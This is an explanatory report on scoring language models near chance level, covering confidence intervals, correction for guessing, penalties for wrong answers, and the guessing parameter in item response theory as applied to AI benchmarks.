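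Repeating a test also leaves the wording of its questions unchanged. *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* (Jo and Wilson, 2025) tested seven small open models on reworded versions of eight tasks. In 38 of the 56 combinations of model and task, the score on the original wording differed systematically from the average over the new wordings, by up to 15 points in either direction. A 15-point shift is about five times the standard error on GPQA Diamond. It could lift a model with no knowledge above the threshold for showing knowledge, or lower a fairly knowledgeable model's score to chance.

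### When a score is not significant

The largest GPT-3 model scored far above chance on MMLU overall but only 26% on college chemistry. The chemistry test has 100 questions, so a 95% confidence interval around 26% runs from about 18% to 35%. If the model either knows an answer or guesses, the upper end corresponds to knowing about 14% of the answers, so the score is compatible with anything from no knowledge of chemistry to a modest amount.

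The interval is more informative than "not significant" because it shows how much knowledge the test could have missed. A score of exactly 25% is consistent with a model answering up to about 9% of the questions without guessing on GPQA Diamond, but only up to about 1% on MMLU.

The usual 95% confidence interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true accuracies and found that with 100 questions, these intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets nothing right, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has no width. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which stays between 0 and 1 and has some width even when the score is zero, or a simple Bayesian interval. For 0 right answers out of 100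 on a free-response test, the Wilson interval extends to 3.7%.

Even a narrow interval describes only the score in one format. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) reports a gap like Falcon-7B's for the open model GPT-NeoX-20B. On ARC-Easy, the model scored 26.5% by letter, which is not significantly above chance, and 72.4% by text.

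## How is a score corrected for guessing, and what does the correction assume?

A model that knows 5% of the answers on a four-option test and guesses the rest has an expected score of 28.75%. Chance correction reverses that calculation and estimates the share of answers known from the score. Schools and testing companies have used it for about a century under the name *formula scoring*, and some AI researchers use it today. The estimate is valid only if, on every question, the test-taker either knows the answer or guesses blindly.

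### From the score to the share of known answers

Suppose a test-taker knows a share x of the answers and guesses evenly among k options on the rest. The expected score is

s = x + (1 − x)/k.

Solving for x gives the corrected score:

x = (s − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k).

A score of 40% on a four-option test becomes (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75, or 20%. The same 40% on a ten-option test becomes (0.40 − 0.10)/0.90, or 33%, because lucky guesses account for less of it.

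The older examination rule starts from the number of right answers R and subtracts a fraction of the wrong answers W:

corrected number right = R − W/(k − 1).

Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow (2023), in *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, trace this rule to a 1924 publication by Holzinger. Its logic is that a blind guesser on a four-option test gets about one answer right for every three wrong, so three wrong answers are a sign of one lucky guess. With 40 right and 60 wrong, the rule gives 40 − 60/3, or 20 out of 100, the same as before. The two versions always agree if the test-taker answers every question. In that case R is a share s of the questions and W a share 1 − s, and

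s − (1 − s)/(k − 1) = (ks − 1)/(k − 1) = (s − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k).

The two formulas disagree when some questions are left blank. *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests* (Frary, 1988) gives the example of a pupil with 25 right, 12 wrong and 13 blank answers on a test of 50 five-option questions. The examination rule gives 25 − 12/4 = 22, or 44%. Putting the raw score of 50% into the other formula gives 37.5%, because that formula counts blanks as wrong guesses.

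Unreadable answers from AI models cause the same problem. Yi-34B-Chat's average of 15% on GPQA Diamond would become −13% after correction. But a model that gave readable answers to only 60% of the questions, all of them guesses, would get 15% right and 45% wrong, and the examination rule would give it 0.

### Noise and negative scores

On questions with k options, correction multiplies every difference between scores by 1/(1 − 1/k), including differences due to luck. The factor is 2 with two options, 1.33 with four and 1.11 with ten. On GPQA Diamond, the standard error of a pure guesser's score grows from 3.1 to 4.1 points. For a model that scores 40%, it grows from 3.5 to 4.6 points, so the corrected score of 20% has a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 29%. Correction doesn't affect how hard it is to show that a model beats chance, because the score's distance from chance and its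 standard error grow by the same factor.

About half of all pure guessers score below chance, and correction makes their scores negative. Nobody can know a negative share of the answers, so some evaluators set negative scores to zero, which is called *clipping*. Clipping raises the scores of unlucky guessers without lowering those of lucky ones, so the average corrected score for guessers ends up above zero.

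The size of this bias follows from the normal approximation. A guesser's corrected score has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation σ of 4.1 points on GPQA Diamond. In the half of cases where the score is positive, it averages σ√(2/π), or about 3.3 points. In the other half clipping makes it 0. The overall average is therefore

σ√(2/π)/2 = σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.40 × 4.1 ≈ 1.6 points.

On the much longer MMLU, the bias is only 0.2 points. It is larger on small tests with few options, and averaging over many such tests doesn't remove it. For example, BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, includes eight tasks with two options and between 178 and 250 questions each (Kearns, 2025, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*). If an evaluator clips each of the eight separately, a pure guesser will average about 2.6 points. Without clipping, the guesser averages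 zero because good and bad luck cancel. It therefore seems better to keep negative scores in any calculation, even if a published table shows them as zero.

### Averages over several benchmarks

On a single benchmark, correction leaves the ranking of models unchanged, because a higher raw score always gives a higher corrected score. (Clipping can create ties at zero.) The ranking can change when an evaluator averages benchmarks with different numbers of options, as with these two invented models:

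| Model | Two-option test | Free-response test | Raw average | Corrected average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 80% | 30% | 55% | 45% |
| E | 70% | 42% | 56% | 41% |

Correction turns the two-option scores into 60% and 40% and leaves the free-response scores unchanged. D's lead on the first test grows from 10 points to 20, while E's lead on the second stays at 12, so D overtakes E. In effect, correction gives more weight to benchmarks with fewer options.

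The best-known AI ranking to use corrected averages was version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public comparison of open-weight models run by the company Hugging Face. The maintainers confirmed to Abulaphia in the company forum thread *are benchmark scores normalised to a baseline?* that version 1 showed raw scores. For version 2, they corrected the score on each of six benchmarks, then averaged the results.

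Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* shows that correcting for guessing can change which benchmarks look hardest. By raw averages, the two hardest appeared to be the competition problems of MATH Level 5 and the ten-option MMLU-Pro. After correction, GPQA took MMLU-Pro's place, because most models scored close to its chance level of 25%. Correction also widens the gaps between models' scores. Llama-3-70B-Instruct had a corrected GPQA score of 4.92, against 19.67 for its base model. Their raw scores were about 28.7% and 39.8%, so a gap of about 15 corrected points was about 11 points of accuracy.

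Hugging Face also gives an example of a changed ranking, but here the change depends on clipping. Model A scores 0% on a free-response test and 52% on a two-option test, and model B scores 10% and 40%. A leads on the raw average, by 26 to 25. Correction changes the two-option scores to 4 and −20, and A still leads, by 2 to −5. B leads, by 5 to 2, only if its −20 is clipped to 0. Hugging Face justifies the clipping by calling 40% an unlucky random score. That is possible on a test of 100 questions, where about 3% of guessers would score 40% or lower. On 250 questions only about one guesser in a thousand would, so something other than luck would probably be making the model choose wrong answers more often.

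The leaderboard clipped negative scores to zero. In *Raw results to normalized results*, a maintainer replied to a question from Ilyasch2 by describing the procedure for MuSR, a set of long reasoning problems in three parts, with two, five and three options. The leaderboard corrected each part with its own chance level and clipped the result before averaging the three. Separate chance levels are sensible here, but Hugging Face had noted that few models beat random guessing on MuSR, so clipping probably biased many of the scores upward.

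MMLU-Pro was harder to correct because its questions have different numbers of options. The leaderboard subtracted 10% anyway, so a pure guesser would still score about one point after the correction. In the thread *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense*, ekurtic proposed grouping the questions by number of options, correcting each group's score and averaging the results. If each group had the same weight, the ten-option questions could count for as little as an eighth of the total, although they make up 83% of the test. Later in the thread, ekurtic preferred to weight every question equally. Frary describes a simple way to do that, by giving 1 point for a right answer and −1/(k − 1) for a wrong one, where k is the question's number of options. A maintainer welcomed the idea, but the thread ended without a fix. The leaderboard stopped taking submissions in March 2025, after evaluating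 4,576 models.

Researchers also correct scores when they predict them from model size. Kearns reports that in 2024 Owen subtracted the chance score, 1/k, from each score, because an S-shaped curve that starts at zero would predict scores below chance for the smallest models. Owen then fitted the curve with an adjustable constant added. Subtraction shifts the scores without stretching them, so on a four-option test the range from 25% to 100% becomes 0% to 75%. The S-curve in the formula Kearns gives still rises by 100 points, so the constant can make it fit at the bottom or the top, but not both. Kearns instead uses a curve that starts at 1/k and rises to 1.

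All of these methods assume that a model with no knowledge scores 1/k, which is too low when researchers report the best of several prompts. Yauney and Mimno expect the best of ten guessers to score 57.5% on a two-option test with 100 questions. The usual correction would turn that score into 15%.

### Partial knowledge and tempting mistakes

Three models can all score 40% on a four-option test, and so get the same corrected score of 20%, in different ways. The first can answer 20% of the questions without guessing and guesses on the rest, as the formula assumes. The second can't answer any question without guessing, but it can rule out two wrong options on 60% of them. It gets half of those right, and a quarter of the others. The third can answer 30% without guessing, picks a tempting wrong option on another 30% and guesses on the remaining 40%. As a measure of how many questions each model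 can answer without guessing, the corrected score is accurate for the first, too high for the second and too low for the third.

The effect of ruling out options is easy to calculate. A test-taker who can eliminate m of the k options and guesses among the others is right with probability 1/(k − m). The expected corrected score per question is then

m/((k − m)(k − 1)).

With four options, eliminating one before guessing gains 1/9 of a point on average, and eliminating two gains 1/3. In Frary's example, a pupil who can eliminate one option on each of 15 questions gains an average of 15/9, or 1⅔ points, without knowing any of the answers. It is reasonable to give some credit for partial knowledge, but Frary warns against reading a corrected score as the score the pupil would have got on a test without answer options.

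Misconceptions can instead push a score below what guessing would be expected to give. *The effect of misinformation, partial information, and guessing on expected multiple-choice test* (1980) compared six ways of answering and scoring multiple-choice tests, and in all six, misinformation led to a lower expected score than complete ignorance. If a tempting wrong answer leaves a model right only 10% of the time on a four-option question, its corrected score on that question is −20%. Clipping that score to zero would make the model look the same as one that guesses.

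The formula also works poorly when a model prefers one letter and the answer key is uneven. Always answering D would earn a corrected score of about 2.5% on all of MMLU and 21% on its college chemistry questions.

### The dispute over formula scoring

Researchers in educational testing have long doubted the know-or-guess assumption. *Survey of Studies on Correction for Guessing and Guessing Instructions*, a 1952 review from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, listed several weaknesses of the mathematical model, including that some pupils are more willing to gamble than others. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called the assumption "usually totally implausible". He still thought formula scoring was clearly better than counting right answers, but for a different reason.

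That reason concerns the questions pupils leave blank. *A test of Frederic Lord's premise relative to formula scoring* (1988) sets out the argument as Lord published it in 1975. Suppose that pupils who know about the deduction for wrong answers leave a question blank only when they would otherwise guess completely at random. Under the examination rule, a blind guess earns 1 point with probability 1/k and loses 1/(k − 1) otherwise. It averages zero, the same as a blank, but adds a variance of 1/(k − 1). If a pupil guesses blindly on 60 four-option questions, the guesses add noise with a standard deviation of √(60/3), or about 4.5 points. Leaving the questions blank avoids this noise and makes the score more reliable.

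The gain from formula scoring may be modest. Lord (1962), in *Formula Scoring and Validity*, calculated that dropping it usually makes little difference to how well a test correlates with what it should predict. The loss can look larger when expressed as the number of extra questions needed to make up for it.

Lord's argument fails if pupils also leave questions blank when they have some idea of the answer. Frary's review describes a 1977 experiment in which he and Cross had students go back to the questions they had left blank. The students got more of them right than chance would predict, and their gains were related to personality. If that is typical, formula scoring gives timid pupils fewer points than bolder pupils with the same knowledge.

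ETS researchers Angoff and Schrader (1981) found otherwise in *A Study of Alternative Methods for Equating Rights Scores to Formula Scores*. They compared instructions that did and didn't mention a deduction, using verbal and chemistry tests for college applicants and a business school admission test. Formula scores were directly comparable under both sets of instructions, as one would expect if the extra answers students gave when the instructions didn't mention a deduction were mostly blind guesses. Albanese reanalysed their data in 1986 and estimated that, in one phase of the study, students would have beaten chance on the questions they skipped. Angoff and Schrader (1986) replied in *A Rejoinder to Albanese, 'The Correction for Guessing'* that his index had serious statistical flaws and gave uninterpretable results on small samples.

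Angoff (1987), in *Does Guessing Really Help?*, then used a verbal test with three parallel sections. He measured how many questions students attempted on one section, their formula score on the second and their ability on the third. Among students of equal ability, the number of questions attempted had almost no correlation with formula score. This is good evidence that caution did little to lower the average student's score, but a correlation across a whole group could miss a substantial loss for a few very cautious students.

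*To Guess or Not to Guess* (1993) applied decision theory to the problem. Under the examination rule, a blind guess is worth the same as a blank on average, and a guess with partial knowledge is worth more, so answering never lowers a test-taker's expected score. The paper recommends counting only right answers, which encourages everyone to answer every question. Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Attali (2004), in *Scoring and Keying Multiple Choice Tests*, called formula scoring "irrational".

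Newer evidence from Dutch medical schools supports the critics. Students there used to take a 200-question progress test that let them choose a question mark instead of an answer and deducted points for wrong answers. In 2022 the schools replaced it with an adaptive test, which adjusts its difficulty to the student and has no question-mark option. Van Wijk, Donkers and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing*, followed 5,914 students from one test to the other. Among students with equal scores on the old test, those who had left more questions unanswered generally did better on the new one. In the first-year group, students who had left one standard deviation more questions unanswered scored on average 0.47 standard deviations higher on the new test. The difference fell to 0.22 in the fifth-year group. The old scores had probably understated the knowledge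 of cautious students, though the two tests differed in other ways, so the question mark may not account for the whole effect.

For students, formula scoring removes some random error but adds a bias against the cautious, a trade-off that *The don't know option in progress testing* also describes. On most AI benchmarks, it has neither effect. When an evaluation program takes the most probable letter as the answer, as in the BIG-Bench Hard results that Kearns uses, the model can't leave a question blank. The corrected scores then contain the same information as the raw ones, in different units.

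### "I don't know" and penalties for wrong answers

Evaluators can change this by letting a model decline to answer. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses d points and "I don't know" earns 0, then answering with a probability p of being right is worth

p − d(1 − p)

on average. This is positive when p is above d/(1 + d). The classical deduction of 1/(k − 1) puts the threshold at 1/k, so it only makes blind guessing pointless. A deduction of 1 raises the threshold to 50%, and a deduction of 3 raises it to 75%.

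AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that the testing company Artificial Analysis released in 2025, deducts a full point for a wrong answer and nothing for declining. Guessing rarely succeeds on its free-response questions, so the deduction mainly discourages confident errors. The score therefore depends on a model's caution as well as its knowledge. A model that answers all of 100 questions and gets 40 right scores −20. One that answers 50, gets 35 right and declines the rest scores 20, despite giving fewer right answers. A model that knows nothing and declines every question scores 0, which is still higher than the first model's score. The score is useful for judging whether a model's answers are reliable, but it can rank one weak model above another that knows more.

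The size of the deduction greatly affects the expected score. Kanzow and colleagues found 21 scoring methods in the literature, with deductions of up to 3 points. A student who knows half the answers on a two-option test and guesses the rest would have an expected score anywhere from 0% to 87.5%, depending on the method.

How blanks are treated can matter even when there are few of them. *Investigating the treatment of missing data in an Olympiad-type test* (Long, Engelbrecht and colleagues, 2016) studied 4,141 contestants in the South African Mathematics Olympiad, where a deduction was meant to give random guessers an average of zero. Only 7.2% of the answers were missing, yet the list of the top 100 contestants changed somewhat depending on whether blanks were counted as wrong or left out of the estimate of ability. Evaluators who let models decline to answer should therefore publish the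 numbers of right, wrong and declined answers separately, so that readers can apply a different deduction or none.

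## What does the guessing parameter do, and can it be estimated for AI models?

Chance correction applies to a whole test and assumes that a test-taker either knows an answer or guesses. The *three-parameter model* makes the same assumption for each question, and lets the probability of knowing the answer rise with ability. Its third parameter, the *guessing parameter* c, is the value that the probability of a right answer approaches as ability falls, and it is above zero on multiple-choice tests. But c is hard to estimate, and a small change in it can greatly change the ability estimates of the weakest models.

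### A curve with a floor

In *The Three-Parameter Model*, a textbook chapter, de Ayala (2022) derives the formula from two cases. A test-taker of ability θ either succeeds through ability, with the two-parameter probability σ(a(θ − b)), or would fail but gets the question right by chance, with probability c. Adding the two gives

P = σ(a(θ − b)) + c(1 − σ(a(θ − b))) = c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b)).

This is the equation behind chance correction, s = x + (1 − x)/k, with σ(a(θ − b)) replacing x, the share of known answers, and c replacing 1/k.

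With c = 0.25, the curve runs from 25% to 100%. The difficulty b still marks its midpoint, but a test-taker whose ability equals b now succeeds 62.5% of the time instead of 50%. The slope at the midpoint also falls from a/4 to a(1 − c)/4, so a four-option question separates neighbouring abilities less sharply than a free-response question with the same a.

The formula assumes that every test-taker has the same chance of guessing a given question correctly. As de Ayala points out, people differ in test-taking skill and willingness to guess, so c may describe the test-takers as much as the question. A language model that always answers A breaks the assumption completely, since it gets every question right where A is correct and no others.

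On school tests, fitted values of c are usually below 1/k because some wrong options attract pupils who don't know the answer. This is why many specialists now call c the "pseudo-guessing" parameter.

### Information near the floor

*Item information* measures how much one answer narrows the estimate of ability. In the three-parameter model it is

I(θ) = a²(Q/P)((P − c)/(1 − c))², where Q = 1 − P.

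With c = 0, this becomes a²PQ, the information in the two-parameter model. Information adds up across questions, and the standard error of an ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. The table compares the two models on a question with a = 1 and b = 0.

| Ability | Chance of success, c = 0 | Chance of success, c = 0.25 | Information, c = 0 | Information, c = 0.25 |
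|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 62.5% | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| −3 | 4.7% | 28.6% | 0.045 | 0.0056 |
| −5 | 0.7% | 25.5% | 0.0066 | 0.00013 |

Guessing removes 40% of the information a question gives at ability 0, almost 90% at −3, and about 98% at −5.

Because of these losses, estimating low abilities precisely requires very long tests. A standard error of half a unit requires a total information of 4. At ability −3, that takes about 90 such questions without guessing and 710 with it. At −5, it takes about 600 without guessing and 31,000 with it, more than twice the length of MMLU.

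The loss of information is so large because guessing keeps the answers noisy. Without guessing, a very weak test-taker fails almost every time, so a single success is strong evidence of some ability. When guessing is possible, weak test-takers often succeed, and their success rate hardly changes with ability. Far below a question's difficulty, with a = 1, each further one-unit drop in ability divides the information by about 2.7 without guessing and by about 7.4 with it.

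If every success comes from either knowledge or luck, the probability that a given right answer came from knowledge is σ(a(θ − b))/P. For the question in the table, this is 80% at ability 0, 17% at −3 and under 3% at −5. A right answer would be seven times as likely from a model at −3 as from one at −5 if neither could guess, but guessing reduces that ratio to 1.12, so a right answer is almost no evidence of the higher ability. Wrong answers are just as weak as evidence, since both models give them more than 70% of the time.

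The same ratio also acts as a weight when a program estimates ability. The maximum-likelihood method picks the θ that makes the observed answers most probable, which requires that

Σ a·(σ/P)·(u − P) = 0,

where u is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and σ is short for σ(a(θ − b)). In the two-parameter model, the weight is simply a. Here it shrinks on questions that are far too hard for the test-taker, so lucky answers to hard questions count for little. Two language models with the same total can therefore receive different abilities, and the one that earned its points on easier questions will generally come out ahead.

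### Scores below the sum of the guessing parameters

A test-taker's expected number of right answers is the sum of P over all questions. As ability falls, this total approaches the sum of the c values but never goes below it. On 198 questions with c = 0.25, that sum is 49.5. A language model with 49 or fewer right answers has scored below the expected total for any finite ability, as would about half of all pure guessers.

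The calculation is simplest when all the questions have the same a, b and c. Maximum likelihood then gives

θ = b + (1/a)·ln((s − c)/(1 − s)),

where s is the share of right answers. Apart from the constants a and b, this is the logit of the corrected score. It falls without limit as s approaches c, and at or below c no finite value fits best. The next table applies the formula with a = 1 and b = 0.

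| Score | Ability if c = 0 | If c = 0.20 | If c = 0.24 | If c = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| 30% | −0.85 | −1.95 | −2.46 | −2.64 |
| 25% | −1.10 | −2.71 | −4.32 | no finite estimate |

Raising the guessing parameter c from 0.20 to 0.25 changes the ability estimate for the model that scored 70% by a tenth of a unit. The chance-level model's estimate is −2.7 when c is 0.20, but it has no finite estimate when c is 0.25. Any capability scale that gives a chance-level model a finite estimate therefore depends on a choice of c, or of something else that has the same effect.

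When questions differ, the pattern of answers matters as well as the total, and some patterns have no single best estimate of ability. De Ayala gives a two-question example that the psychometrician Fumiko Samejima published in 1973. The harder question has a = 2, b = 0 and c = 0.25, and the easier one has a = 1, b = −0.5 and c = 0. The probability of getting the harder one right and the easier one wrong peaks at about 0.24 near ability −0.05. As ability falls from there without limit, the probability dips and then rises towards 0.25. A test-taker with this pattern may be average and have slipped on the easier question, or may be extremely weak and have guessed the harder one. Yen, Burket and Sykes found multiple peaks for up to 3.1% of test-takers in a study of 14 real data sets.

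School testing programmes can't leave pupils without a score, so they use rules from outside the model. Lord's 1980 book on item response theory and Kolen and Brennan's textbook on test equating both discuss the problem for programmes that convert scores between two versions of a test. One rule matches 0 on the first version to 0 on the second, matches the sum of c on the first to the sum of c on the second, and draws a straight line between those two points. If the sums are 10 and 12, a score of 5 on the first version becomes 6 on the second. Many programmes also set a lowest reportable scale score and give it to everyone who would fall below it. Both rules are reasonable ways to issue results, but neither measures how weak a pupil is.

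### How a prior takes over

A Bayesian estimate is always finite, because it combines the answers with a *prior*, a distribution of abilities assumed before seeing those answers. Near the floor, the prior largely determines the estimate.

Suppose a language model answers 200 questions, all with a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0.25, and gets 50 right. If the prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the most probable ability is about −2.6. With a standard deviation of 2 it is −3.2, and with 3 it is −3.6. For a model that gets 140 of the same questions right, the estimate changes only from 0.39 to 0.40 across the same three priors. A table of results would show one ability estimate for each model, although only the second model's estimate comes mainly from its answers.

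Programs also use priors when they estimate the questions' parameters. *Linking Item Response Model Parameters* (van der Linden and Barrett, 2015) describes the usual procedure in the testing industry. The program first treats the test-takers as a random sample from a population, usually one with a standard normal distribution of ability, and estimates a, b and c for each question. It then treats those values as known and estimates each person's ability.

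A normal distribution of ability is plausible for pupils in one school grade, but harder to defend for language models of several generations, because a data set contains whichever models somebody chose to test. Adding a few hundred recent models would change the sample's average and spread, and therefore where the prior places a model that scores at chance.

### Why answers barely determine c

A parameter is *identified* if no other value would produce the same probabilities for every possible set of answers. If it isn't, even unlimited data can't determine its value. For example, the whole ability scale can be shifted or stretched without changing the probabilities, but this is harmless because its zero and unit can be set by convention. The guessing parameter can create a more serious identification problem.

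van der Linden and Barrett discuss an example, found earlier by Gunter Maris, in which all questions have the same discrimination. With a = 1, the three-parameter formula becomes

P = (e^θ + c·e^b)/(e^θ + e^b).

If we add a constant to e^θ for every test-taker and subtract it from both e^b and c·e^b for every question, every probability stays the same, because the constant cancels in the numerator and in the denominator. The table shows the result for one question and three language models when the constant is 0.2.

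| | Original value | Alternative value |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing parameter | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Difficulty | 0 | −0.22 |
| Ability of a strong model | 2 | 2.03 |
| Ability of a weak model | −3 | −1.39 |
| Ability of a very weak model | −5 | −1.58 |

The strong model barely moves, but the distance between the two weak ones shrinks from 2 units to 0.19. Both columns predict the same answers, so no experiment with these questions could show which distance is right without outside knowledge. Noventa, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *On the Identifiability of 3- and 4-Parameter Item Response Theory Models*, report that fixing the difficulty and guessing parameter of one question is enough in this case, as long as at least two test-takers differ in ability. Including a free-response question whose answer nobody could plausibly guess would supply the missing value of c, because its c is almost exactly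 0.

The guessing parameter is also hard to estimate when all the test-takers have the same ability. Each question then has only one success rate, and many combinations of a, b and c produce it.

Van der Linden and Barrett wrote in 2015 that nobody knew whether c was identified in the full model, where questions differ in discrimination. Noventa and colleagues report that Wu has since shown that it is identified in the version that gives each test-taker a separate ability parameter. Once the zero and unit of the ability scale are fixed, four test-takers with different abilities and two questions with different discriminations are enough. Noventa and colleagues knew of no such result for the version that programs usually fit, which treats abilities as a sample from a population.

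Noventa and colleagues also trace the problem to a more general one, using knowledge space theory, which describes test-takers by the set of questions they have mastered. Suppose that 20% of test-takers at some ability know an answer and the rest guess with a 25% chance of success. Then 40% answer correctly, the same share as if 40% knew the answer and nobody guessed. Repeating this substitution at every ability gives a different curve for knowledge that fits the same answers. The new curve generally won't have the S-shape of σ, and giving it that shape requires a different distribution of abilities. Separating knowledge from luck therefore depends on the assumed shape of the curve, which is an uncomfortable basis for claims about models far below a test's level.

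Even when c is identified in principle, two very different values can fit real data almost equally well. De Ayala compares a question with a = 0.8, b = −0.05 and c = 0.435 to one with a = 0.56, b = −1.8 and c = 0. Between abilities −1 and 3, their curves differ by less than two percentage points. At −5, a test-taker would answer the first correctly 45% of the time and the second 14% of the time. If nobody in the sample has an ability below −1, the data provide almost no evidence about which curve is right.

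Very weak test-takers provide the evidence needed to estimate c. Their success rate on a question is close to c whether their ability is −5 or −10, so the share who answer it correctly is a direct estimate of c. For the same reason, their answers can't distinguish between those abilities. A data set can therefore include enough weak models to estimate c without providing enough information to estimate the ability of any of them.

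Estimating c takes many weak models because each question has its own c. If floor-level models answered independently, it would take 75 of them to estimate a c of 0.25 with a standard error of 5 percentage points, and 12 would give a standard error of 12.5 points. Real models often share habits, which makes the estimates worse. The 435 small models in *A Night at the LLM Zoo* almost always chose the same letter on MMLU. Estimating c from their answers alone would give values near 1 for questions where that letter was correct and near 0 for all others.

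Simulations show that the guessing parameter, c, is hard to estimate even with well-behaved test-takers. In a 1987 study by Wendy Yen, summarised by de Ayala, programs fitted the model to answers from 1,000 simulated people. Estimated item difficulties correlated with the true values at 0.97 or higher, while the correlations for c ranged from 0.11 to 0.54.

### Does the third parameter improve the fit on AI data?

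Adding a parameter to every question nearly always improves a statistical model's fit to the data, so researchers commonly use criteria that subtract a penalty for each parameter, such as the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). Both start from the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the fitted model gives to the observed answers. Under AIC, a parameter is worth adding if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 1. Under BIC, the required gain grows with the number of test-takers and is about 2.6 for 170.

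Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected answers from 192 language models to eight safety benchmarks with a total of 5,255 questions. They fitted models with one to four parameters per question to each benchmark. The three-parameter model had a better AIC than the two-parameter model only on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that a safe language model should refuse, and its BIC was worse on all eight benchmarks. The improvement on HarmBench was 60 AIC points, a log-likelihood gain of about 1.1 per question, which is barely above the gain of 1 per question needed to improve AIC when each question has an extra parameter.

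These results are only weak evidence about multiple-choice tests. The language models wrote free responses, and a grading program counted a response as right if it judged it safe or truthful. With no options to guess among, c should be close to zero, so it isn't surprising that including it didn't help. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest that lenient grading created the floor on HarmBench. The comparison may also be somewhat biased against the larger model. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, the penalty for 520 extra parameters is 1,040 points, but AIC rose by 1,132. The three-parameter model therefore fitted worse than the two-parameter model it contains, which can't happen when its parameters are at their best-fitting values. The priors on c, or a failure to find the best fit, must have interfered.

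In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), Dhar, Peng and Søgaard tested about 100 instruction-tuned models with fewer than 20 billion parameters on translated versions of two benchmarks. They used Global MMLU, which is multiple-choice, in seven languages and six subject areas, and MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems without answer options, in eleven languages. The three-parameter item response model fitted 43 of the 53 resulting sets of answers more closely than the two-parameter model did.

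Dhar and colleagues compared the fits without penalizing the extra parameters. On Global MMLU, the average gain in log-likelihood was about 0.003 per answer. With 103 models answering each question, the gain was roughly 0.3 per question, well short of the 1 that AIC requires for each extra parameter. On MGSM, the average gain rounds to zero. The two studies therefore agree better than their main results suggest, and neither clearly justifies including c on fit alone.

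As well as a better fit, including c might give better predictions of a model's accuracy on a whole benchmark from a small, adaptively chosen part of it. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this using results for more than 3,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. The table gives the average error in the predicted accuracy, in percentage points, and the average number of questions asked under the strictest of three stopping rules.

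| Benchmark | Error, three-parameter | Error, two-parameter | Questions, three-parameter | Questions, two-parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 2.3 | 4.9 | 48 | 61 |
| ARC | 3.2 | 6.8 | 89 | 135 |
| HellaSwag | 2.0 | 3.5 | 41 | 81 |
| GSM8K | 3.9 | 3.6 | 70 | 100 |
| WinoGrande | 4.8 | 2.5 | 70 | 198 |

The three-parameter model predicted accuracy better on three benchmarks and with fewer questions. On GSM8K, which has no answer options, the two models were nearly equal. The two-parameter model did better on WinoGrande, which is puzzling because WinoGrande has two options per question and so the highest chance level of the multiple-choice benchmarks with a fixed number of options. The two-parameter model used more questions there, but that doesn't fully explain its advantage. Under the loosest stopping rule, its error was 3.6 points after only 51 questions, still lower than the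 three-parameter model's error after 70.

The comparison was also mixed for estimates of ability. The three-parameter model was consistently better on TruthfulQA, while on ARC the two-parameter model had slightly smaller errors but used more questions. These errors measure how closely an estimate from a short test matches one from the full set of questions, so they can't show whether either estimate is accurate for a weak AI model.

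Li and colleagues removed models below the 0.1st percentile before fitting, because those models' near-zero response patterns made the three-parameter estimates unstable. This excluded only a handful of models, but the floor matters most for them. Between 23% and 31% of the models moved by more than ten places when the researchers ranked them by estimated ability, which takes account of individual questions, instead of accuracy.

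Using estimates of c to choose questions can also make a shortened test worse at reproducing the full test's rankings. Dhar and colleagues kept the half of each test with the most information at ability 0 and checked whether it ranked new models as the full test did. On Global MMLU, selecting by the difficulties from the three-parameter model gave a median rank correlation of 0.89. Adding discrimination lowered it to 0.78, and adding c lowered it to 0.69, about what a random half would give. On MGSM, adding c made almost no difference.

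### What fitted values of c measure

Li and colleagues warn against interpreting c as guessing when the test-takers are language models. A high c could come from a preference for certain answers, the wording of the prompt, how the model generates text, memorised questions or learned shortcuts.

The results of Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, support this warning. They fitted a four-parameter model to the answers of 12 language models on 11 benchmarks with 41,871 questions:

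P = c + (d − c)σ(a(θ − b)).

The fourth parameter, d, is the ceiling on the success rate that very strong models approach, just as c is the floor. It can fall below 1 when a question is ambiguous or has a faulty answer key. One neural network estimated the models' abilities, and another estimated the four parameters of each question.

The average c was highest on three multiple-choice tests, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and MMLU, as expected if c reflects guessing. But HumanEval had a higher average c than the four-option GPQA Diamond, even though it asks for working computer programs, which models can't produce by picking at random. In the benchmark rankings that Zhou and colleagues publish, easier benchmarks tended to have higher values of c, with a rank correlation of about 0.85, which suggests another explanation. Few of the models may have been weak enough to fail the easy questions, so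 the fitting program could not tell an easy question from one with a high floor.

Zhou and colleagues interpret unusually high values of c as a warning that the models may have seen the questions during training. This is possible, but they estimated four parameters per question from only 12 answers, one from each model, and only four of the models were deliberately weak. When they refitted the statistical model to random subsets of the questions, the new estimates of c correlated at 0.82 or more with the originals. This shows that the procedure is stable, but because the refits used the same 12 models, they can't show what estimates a larger group of weak models would have produced.

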